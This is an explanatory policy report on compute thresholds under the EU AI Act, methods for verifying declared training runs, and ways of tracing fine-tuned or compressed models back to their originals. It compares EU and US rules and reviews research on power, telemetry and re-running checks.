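Under the rule proposed by Casper and colleagues, if ten models are derived from one parent model, the parent's training would presumably count in full towards each. A research project may also benefit every model the company later builds, which makes it hard to divide the project's compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, and propose that developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check. This seems the most useful of their ideas, because it would still work if a regulator chose different exceptions. The Commission asks only for one total and a description of the method, so officials who later decided to include parent models would have to ask every developer for the missing figure.

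The Commission's own list also leaves at least one case unclear. Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and release the best. The rejected versions resemble the 90 discarded practice problems, since the developer needed them to find the best one, but they also resemble a failed experiment. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them out. Under the Commission's rules, a developer could argue for counting them or for leaving them out, and if it had trained five versions, its total could be five times higher with them included.

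### How much the figures can differ

Developers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and have crossed the threshold without knowing it or breaking the counting rules. Two developers that each used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP could report 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, and both would be within the margin. Notifications give compute to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than this, since a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ could mean anything between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10²⁵.

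The Commission only has to sort models into two groups, so it can tolerate a 30% margin of error that would be useless to nuclear inspectors looking for a few missing kilograms. The error makes no difference for a model far from the threshold, but it matters for a developer close to it, which also has the most to gain from a low figure. That developer may not simply subtract 30%, because the rules call for its best estimate and a record of its assumptions. But if it chose the lowest plausible value for every uncertain input, officials would struggle to detect this from the total.

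Utilisation is probably the easiest input to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. In one short stage, 16 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ran for 10,674 seconds at an assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For the largest model, the developers used utilisation rates measured on a smaller one and got a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half that total. Both figures are far below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the choice had no legal effect, but for a model near the threshold it would have determined whether the total crossed it.

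One of the measured rates was 85%, which is very high for a share of peak speed. Monitoring software often reports the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is running well below its peak speed. The guidelines refer only to "GPU utilisation", without specifying which measure, but the formula gives the right answer only with the share of peak speed.

The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. At the same utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days using 8 bits. A developer that switched to 8 bits but kept the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion in the formula would report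 half the compute it had used.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same rule because, it argues, capability depends mainly on the number of operations. The rule also avoids the need to agree on how much an 8-bit operation should count. Two developers who train the same model on the same data will report about the same total, even if one uses numbers with fewer bits. However, the total does not reflect how much hardware a developer needed.

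### The American thresholds

American lawmakers have generally chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. The 10,000 chips above would need nearly ten months to reach it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the order also covered companies that rent out large clusters, defined as clusters with fast connections between machines and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could pass the European threshold in 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

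In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have set one compute threshold for new models and another for further work on models already covered. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which model weights needed an export licence, but the new administration dropped the scheme that May. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use the same figure to define the models they cover.

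EU and US compute totals are not directly comparable, because the rules differ in what they count as well as in their thresholds. The US executive order left out the generation of synthetic data, which the EU includes. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating that data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. A developer operating in both markets may have to keep two totals for the same model.

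### Does compute still indicate capability?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, made the most detailed case against compute totals in an article co-written with authors from a Google DeepMind newsletter. Google DeepMind trains models above the threshold, so it has an interest in the question, but the article's examples come mostly from other companies. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

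Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, probably started from its earlier model GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had spent on pre-training GPT-4o. On a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% at its highest setting and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard competition mathematics, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch believes the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

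This jump is barely visible in a compute total. Epoch estimates GPT-4o's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extra training would raise the total to at most 4.2 × 10²⁵. These are outside estimates, and some of o1's advantage came from spending longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero separates the effect of extra training from that of longer answering time a little better. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

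Distillation and reward models pose a different problem, because the EU does not fully count their compute even though they can matter a great deal. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the compute. Meta used Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, to train the smaller ones. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU has already addressed Epoch's objection about synthetic data, at least for text that a model writes for training. It is less clear how to count the compute used when a model designs whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as in the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's work on Kimi K2.

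A model's abilities also depend on its harness and on how long it can run on each task, but neither adds to its training compute. Running a trained model is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the compute thresholds it examined imposes duties based on the amount of inference.

Epoch AI still favours using compute as a first filter, followed by evaluations to determine what the models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but found no other measure that works as well before a model's release. They recommend setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

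This defence depends on the assumption that the models of most concern will still be among those with the largest compute totals. The assumption has been reasonable so far, because the companies with the most chips also tend to have the best distillation and reasoning methods. If it fails, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to learn of the model without a notification. Officials would be in a position a little like the IAEA's before 1991, with good records of what producers declared and few leads on anything else.

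### How many models are above the line

There is no reliable public count of models that now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI searched developers' releases, test rankings and download sites and found 33 models at or above the threshold, plus 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It counted versions built on the same base model only once. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's video generator Veo 3, so the number today is almost certainly higher.

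Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer had published too little about a language model, Epoch often inferred the model's compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission's rules have faults, but they should still produce much better figures than outsiders can.

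The list already exceeded the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would keep the list short for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above that level by 2026, but more than 200 by 2030.

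The Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Epoch estimates that two large models from the French company Mistral used 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so both would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

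In early 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to a change, and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission appears not to have changed the threshold since then, as *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still lists 10²⁵ as in force.

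The case for raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. As developers spend more on compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Their developers could each ask for an exemption, but the Commission would have to examine every request. However, a higher threshold would also leave out more of the capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given model keeps halving every nine months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁵ in two and a half years, and under a 10²⁶ threshold its developer would not have to notify the Commission.

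## Checking a declared training run

A developer that notifies the Commission of a large training run sends a single figure for total compute and explains how it calculated it. Officials can check the arithmetic, but they need other evidence to check the total itself. In 2026 researchers showed that they could usually tell from a chip's electric current or built-in sensors whether it was training a model. However, they tested at most eight chips at a time, and measuring how much compute a run used is harder than recognising that it is training.

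Suppose a developer declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 rented H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. The run would have taken just over 58 days, or 14 million chip-hours. The table lists the evidence officials could check the declaration against, and the common standard each kind of evidence would need before officials could compare developers.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it could show | Standard it needs |
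|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Cloud company | Number of chips and hours | One log format, chip and customer identifiers |
| Electricity use | Grid company or owner of the meter | About 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh) | Rules on where the meter sits and how often it takes a reading |
| Hardware counters | Whoever runs the chips | Whether the chips were training | One definition for each counter |
| Training logs and saved models | Developer | The stages of the run, in order | One log format, rules on how often to save |
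| Partial re-running | Authority or a trusted data centre | Whether the declared work produces the saved models | A full record of code, data and settings, and a permitted margin of difference |

### What the cloud company knows

The easiest check uses the developer's own figures. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two estimates of the same run, one based on the hardware and one based on the size of the model and its training data. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only an implausible gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. This makes the test very loose near a legal threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 0.9 × 10²⁵ would fall on opposite sides of it, but the gap between them would be far less than tenfold. The check would also miss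 a developer that falsified both estimates consistently.

They also recommend that the notification give the number and type of chips for each stage of training, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. Officials could later compare this plan with the records of the company that rented out the chips.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already log their customers' chip use for billing. In the example, the logs should show 14 million chip-hours. From that figure alone, officials could conclude only that the run took at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the chips would perform at full speed. A closer estimate would require data on how hard the chips worked, such as the traffic between them. Erben and colleagues point to a published list of data fields that a regulator could request. This list might serve as a first draft of a common log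 format.

These records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. A developer can also spread a run over several cloud companies. If three companies each hosted a third of the run in the example, each would see less than 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only someone with all three sets of records would know that the total had passed 10²⁵. Cloud companies could identify their large customers, as banks must, and report each customer under a common code so that officials could add up the records. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as a precedent. A permanent identifier for each chip would also prevent officials from counting the same chip twice.

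About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to make such reporting compulsory. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof.

### What electricity use can show

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the declared run should have used about 14 GWh. A meter reading close to that would support the developer's account of how many chips it used and for how long. But if the chips drew the same power at any utilisation, 14 GWh would fit a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% of peak speed just as well as one of 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

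The energy needed for each operation also varies a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. Most of the difference came from numerical precision. They then asked how much undeclared computation an operator could add before the chip used more energy than the declared work could plausibly explain.

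In the experiment, the hidden operations equalled 41% of what the chip could have performed at full speed. The theoretical upper limit was 116%. It can exceed 100% because capacity is defined at the precision of the declared work, and hidden work at a lower precision runs faster. If the same shares held for the 10,000 chips in the example, a meter could miss between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least as much as the developer declared. This is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out the limit for a whole data centre. The upper limit also assumes that the hidden operations multiply zeros, which uses very little energy but trains nothing.

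The limit falls to 34% if the authority re-runs the declared work on its own chips to measure the energy it needs, and also knows the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing the clock speed is in use, and without it the limit stays at about 100%. They reach 5.9%, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example, only by also assuming that the hidden work resembles part of a real language model and that the chips are already warmed up.

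### Telling training from other work

A data centre may use the same chips to train models, to run finished ones (inference) and for work unrelated to AI. Nvidia's chips continuously report readings such as temperature, power, memory use and clock speed, known as telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second from nine types of chip and used them to train a program to recognise training, which it did correctly 98.2% of the time. The readings reveal nothing about the model's weights or data, so developers have less reason to object to sharing them.

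The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. In a data centre running only inference on 10,000 chips, that would mean around 300 false alarms at any moment, although officials could look for groups of chips that stayed flagged for days. The readings also don't give a FLOP total, partly because their "utilisation" figure often means the share of time a chip is busy, not the share of its peak speed.

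The operator's software reports the readings, so the operator could falsify them. This matters less when a cloud company checks a customer, because the company controls the machines. An authority checking the cloud company itself would need chips with tamper-resistant reporting, which don't exist yet.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

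At a large site, an authority might have only one power meter for the whole building. Chips training a model together pause computing about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect it. The method would also flag other loads with a similar rhythm.

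Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 chip while it did the declared work, and used a program to flag any readings that looked different. The program therefore needed no examples of forbidden work.

| Test | Hardware | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | Nine chip models, up to 8 chips per machine | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
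| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, current probe and recordings of declared work | One H200 | All flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues, meter for the whole site | Simulation only | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

Kimpson's result looks best, but he did not test the disguise that worked best in the two tests above his in the table, and his model had only 168 million parameters. Disguise also slowed training by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and small-scale experiments suggest that the disguise that worked best against the site meter would require roughly two to nearly four times as much compute.

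An alarm from Kimpson's program means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which may be harmless. He compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The check depends heavily on the recordings. When he left out one kind of declared work, the program sounded the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, so the fault was obvious. But with a different faulty set of recordings, the program missed all 188 periods of hidden training. An inspector could discover this kind of failure by running some training openly to see whether the alarm sounds. Inspectors would also need to watch the original recordings being made, so that the operator could not slip forbidden work into them.

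### A shared set of measurements

Researchers have few recordings from large clusters on which to develop these methods. Under a September 2026 proposal, publicly funded clusters would collect them, starting with chip telemetry as a common measure because the chips already produce it. Individual researchers would publish such data but lack large enough clusters, and the AI companies that have them probably won't publish what each chip was doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the Swiss use it to train Apertus, a model with public weights and training data.

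The clusters would publish their readings and label each job as training, inference or non-AI work. Researchers could use the data to compare detection methods and agree on definitions, and could later add measurements of power and network traffic. The proposal is modelled on Galmon, a network that volunteers built in about two months after Europe's Galileo navigation satellites failed for a week in 2019. Unlike satellite signals, which anyone with a receiver can monitor, chip readings are available outside the data centre only if the operator releases them.

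Participation would be voluntary, so at first the scheme would mostly cover operators that nobody is worried about. A company might also join and then argue that it needed no further checks. Still, the scheme could produce agreed definitions and test data before any law required them. By contrast, American swap dealers had no agreed format when they began reporting in 2012.

### Re-running part of the training

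Developers keep logs of a training run and save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, at intervals. These records should show the model improving as it worked through the data. The developer produces them all, so they need some protection against later changes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that records signed fingerprints of the files during training, so anyone can tell whether a file has changed since. The prototype is for small tasks involving tables and images. Such a system could standardize the format of training records, but it would not reveal training done outside it.

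To test whether the logged work took place, an authority could repeat some of it. It would load one saved copy of the model, train it with the same code and data to the point where the developer saved the next copy, and compare the result with that next copy. The two may not match exactly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A standard would therefore have to set the largest acceptable difference.

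Suppose the developer in the example saved 1,000 copies at equal intervals. Each stretch between two copies would then take 2 × 10²² FLOP. If a tenth of the stretches were false, an authority that re-ran five at random would have a 41% chance of picking at least one false one. For a 95% chance, it would have to re-run 29. That would take 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under 3% of the original run, or about 17 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

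At this scale, re-running is still only a proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists detecting records designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. The authority would also need the developer's code, data and unfinished models, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done.

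### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Re-running can confirm the declared work but can't rule out other work on the same chips. Several proposals would therefore have operators account for all the time their chips were available. This approach, called compute accounting, is meant to work somewhat like the closing inventory of a nuclear plant.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would issue a receipt for each job without revealing the job's contents, which would also help protect trade secrets. The FLOP on all the receipts would have to add up to the data centre's capacity. In the example, the chips could have performed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer declared 2 × 10²⁵. Ordinary waiting time should account for the remaining 3 × 10²⁵, but some of it could be undeclared work. To check, officials would need to know what utilisation to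 expect from a particular model on a particular cluster, which Baker and colleagues count as another open problem.

Officials could also do the accounting in chip-hours, since they would only have to show that most of that time did not go into a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests arranging chips meant only for inference in small groups with connections too slow for large-scale training. Officials would then not need to classify every job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence for later checks.

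### Chips outside any scheme

These checks only work if the authority knows that a cluster exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, based on company announcements, compulsory reports and chip makers' records of large sales. If each chip had a permanent identifier, officials could trace chips from the factory to their owners and notice when a large batch didn't turn up in any declared data centre. So far only a few companies have enough chips for a run above the EU threshold, so the map would be fairly small.

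Electricity use is a weaker lead. A grid company would notice a new customer drawing 10 megawatts, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that other large sites draw as much and that nothing visible from outside shows that the load is for AI. The paper treats power data mainly as a complement to satellite images. Officials could also estimate a released model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI's estimates of this kind are accurate enough to identify a model far above the threshold but not one close to it.

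Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical checks until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology, though it is unclear how well they would work if the people involved stayed loyal or lied convincingly. The EU's general whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

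## Identifying models by their files and records

An authority that has checked a training run also needs to recognise the resulting model after someone releases, alters or renames it. The software industry has common formats for model files, signatures that show whether a file has changed, and inventories of what went into it. Officials can use these to reliably identify an exact copy of a model. Tracing an altered copy to the original is harder and depends largely on whether someone recorded where it came from.

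### What a model file contains

A model's weights are stored in tables of numbers called tensors, and a language model usually has hundreds of them. A program that loads the model needs each tensor's name, its dimensions and the way its numbers are stored. Many developers used to save the tensors and these details with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing data. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the data that can run any code the file's author chose. Opening a stranger's model could therefore install malware, and an inspector opening a developer's files would run the same risk.

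The safetensors format stores only data. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header, which is readable text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves (specification on docs.rs, *Crate safetensors*). The files also load quickly, which helped make the format popular.

A sample header in mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* lists a tensor called "fc.weight", with type F32 and shape 10 by 784. The tensor therefore holds 7,840 numbers, and F32 means that each takes up 32 bits, or four bytes, for a total of 31,360 bytes. An inspector could guess from the shape that the model sorts images 28 pixels square, which have 784 pixels, into ten classes. But researchers use images of that size for both handwritten digits and items of clothing, and the header doesn't show which the model learned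 to sort.

An inspector can work out a large model's parameter count, layer sizes and numerical precision from the file's header, without running anything. The parameter count is hard to misstate, because the loading software rejects a file if a tensor's shape does not match its allotted space (docs.rs). However, the header does not show how the model behaves, what data it was trained on or how much compute training took. The format also has no field for the number of training tokens, which the Commission's compute formula requires.

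A developer can add free text to the header, but the format doesn't specify what the text should contain. The EU asks for this kind of information on a separate documentation form.

An ONNX file holds a model's weights and describes the calculations that use them, so that a model built with one company's software can run on another's. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, keeps the model's settings and vocabulary in the same file as the weights.

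### Hashes, signatures and inventories

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. If an authority kept the hashes of a model it had tested, it could later check whether the released files were identical.

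The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a specification for signing models. The signing software lists every file with its hash, signs the whole list with the developer's private key and saves the result separately, so the method works with any file format (OpenSSF). A user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. OpenSSF says this is useful because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way.

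A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of a particular key signed them, but not that the signer trained the model or that the model is safe. The specification also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves. An authority would therefore need a register linking keys to developers, much as the Legal Entity Identifier links codes to firms.

Inventories describe what went into a model. Software companies already keep a "bill of materials" for their programs so they can find every product that contains a faulty component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. The AI extension of SPDX can represent models, datasets and the relationships between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with an origin and a licence (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*).

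The inventory and the signature are separate documents. On the signing project's public issue tracker, the user ralphbean asked whether the signature should also cover the hashes of other records, such as the inventory. If it doesn't, someone could remove the inventory and the signature would still be valid.

### A signed model, fine-tuned and compressed

Suppose company A releases a model with 7 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers in safetensors files, and signs it. Company B fine-tunes the model on medical text and releases the result. A hobbyist, C, then compresses B's version to about four bits per number so it can run on a laptop, and saves it as a GGUF file. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

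| | A's original | B's fine-tuned version | C's compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 GB | 14 GB | About 4 GB |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Precision | 16 bits | 16 bits | About 4 bits |
| Hash | 3f9a… | c127… | 80be… |
| A's signature | Valid | Does not match | Does not match |

Model B has the same tensors as model A, with changed weight values, so their headers can be identical. An inspector who looked only at the headers could not tell the models apart. Their hashes differ, but nobody can tell from two different hashes whether the files are related.

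If developer B builds a model from A's, and C builds one from B's, a dangerous flaw in A's model could affect all three. Officials would want a list of every model derived from A's. B could make this possible by recording the name and hash of A's model in an inventory, and C could do the same for B's. If B omits the entry, C's record leads back only to B, even if C is honest. B can still validly sign its own files, so a valid signature doesn't show that the inventory is complete.

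### How often the link is recorded

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosted about 2.9 million of them in July 2026. It has an optional field for the "base model" from which a developer started, but nobody checks the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count by other researchers in which more than 60% of models had no documented base model. Some of these have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch.

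Developers can also name the parent in the model card, the page that describes a model to its users. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on the site and found that about 60% had no card, or one with no useful information about the model's origins. The other cards often named only the first model in the family, and the study estimated from a sample of 500 cards that fewer than half named the immediate parent, which would be about a fifth of all models. A year later, about 67% of models had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), compared with at most 64% in the earlier study.

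A model's parent is sometimes named outside the base-model field. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on about 2,000 models with known parents. The program took the first model name in each card's text as the parent and was right 54% of the time. Some models also come with a settings file that names the parent. When *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared these files with the base-model field, the two agreed wherever both were filled in.

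An authority could require inventories in a standard format, but that alone would not fill the gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to produce CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had all the fields the format requires. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were meaningful. About 39% of the inventories named a dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

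The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every inventory, which suggests that the tool never fills them in. Erfan and colleagues also did not count any field specifically for the parent model, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that an official could trace a model's lineage.

A legal duty to pass on information doesn't guarantee that people will do it. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues looked at datasets and models that came with a complete licence and notice. Only 28% of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 6% of the applications that used such models kept the model's. Nobody routinely checks these notices, so more people might keep them if an authority did.

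### Inferring descent from the weights

Where no record exists, investigators can compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained separately. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote a program that reads about half a million weights of each kind from the same positions in two models and calculates a similarity score. A score near 1 means the two sets of weights are almost proportional, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

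The program combines this score with three other comparisons. It correctly identified the parents of all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. It needs to read only 100–300 MB of a model whose full download is about 15 GB. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge, the author had published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for the three parents, and the program estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

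In the example above, an official could probably use a program like this to link C's file to A's model without any records. But rounding to four bits per number changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the official might not be able to tell whether C had compressed A's original or B's version of it.

The test was small, and both authors work independently of any institution. They accept that a determined developer could disguise a model's weights. The program also cannot detect distillation, because a model trained only on another model's outputs does not copy that model's weights. The Commission's rules leave out the original model's compute, so neither the weights nor the compute total of a distilled model is certain to show that it learned from another model.

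A similarity score may also fail to show which of two models came first. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Meta's LLaMA-2, but their score is the same whichever of two models is the parent. A dated register entry could help settle the order.

A dispute in July 2025 showed why it would help to have a neutral body do the comparison. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir put the usual figure for unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying the model, and the group's analysis then disappeared from the internet. No independent organisation could repeat the calculation.

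### Models whose files stay private

Developers adopted these formats because they were convenient and secure. A company that sells access to a model over the internet never gives its customers the files, so it can store the weights however it likes and need not sign them or publish an inventory.

Outsiders can still compare how such models respond to questions. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a test of descent that requires only querying the model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs and also works on models that share no weights, but it treats a match as a lead to investigate.

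In March 2026 Cursor, an American programming software company, released the coding model Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours a developer noticed the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in data returned by Cursor's servers, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor then confirmed the link and said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute. It had permission to use the model through a commercial partner. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a co-founder who called the omission "a miss". If Cursor had renamed the model on its servers, the link might have taken much longer to find.

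American officials had no register of such links. Two US House committees spent months investigating how widely American companies were using Chinese models, and published their report in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### A register of frontier models

Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed a national register of the most advanced models in July 2023. They suggested starting with models just beyond GPT-4, then the largest available. Before offering such a model in the country, a developer would have to disclose its size, training compute and data, the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Only the government would see the information, and developers would face penalties for fraud or omissions.

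Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, as banks must check that a business exists before opening an account for it. Foreign developers would have to register to reach the market. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model, so the register could serve as an "off-switch". Hadfield suggests that software might need to check a model's status every time someone uses it.

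This would work best for models that developers run on their own servers. Suspending an open model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and Hadfield leaves open whether a company using one internally would need to check the register. She expected open models to fall outside the scheme because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That assumption is no longer safe, since Composer 2 outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own test.

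The register would also need a rule for when an altered model counts as a new one. Stored hashes would let it recognise exact copies, but B's fine-tuned version would look like a completely new model unless B had to name the model it was based on.

### China's register of AI services

China has run a register of generative AI services since 2024. Companies must file a service through their local internet regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*). An application that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration. A 2024 draft security standard described by Hadfield would also require a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly".

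At the end of 2025 the register held 748 services and 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245 services and 955 applications, according to a notice by the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The notice also requires applications to display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use, prominently or on their product page. Anyone can therefore trace an application one step back to a registered model, which Cursor's customers could not do.

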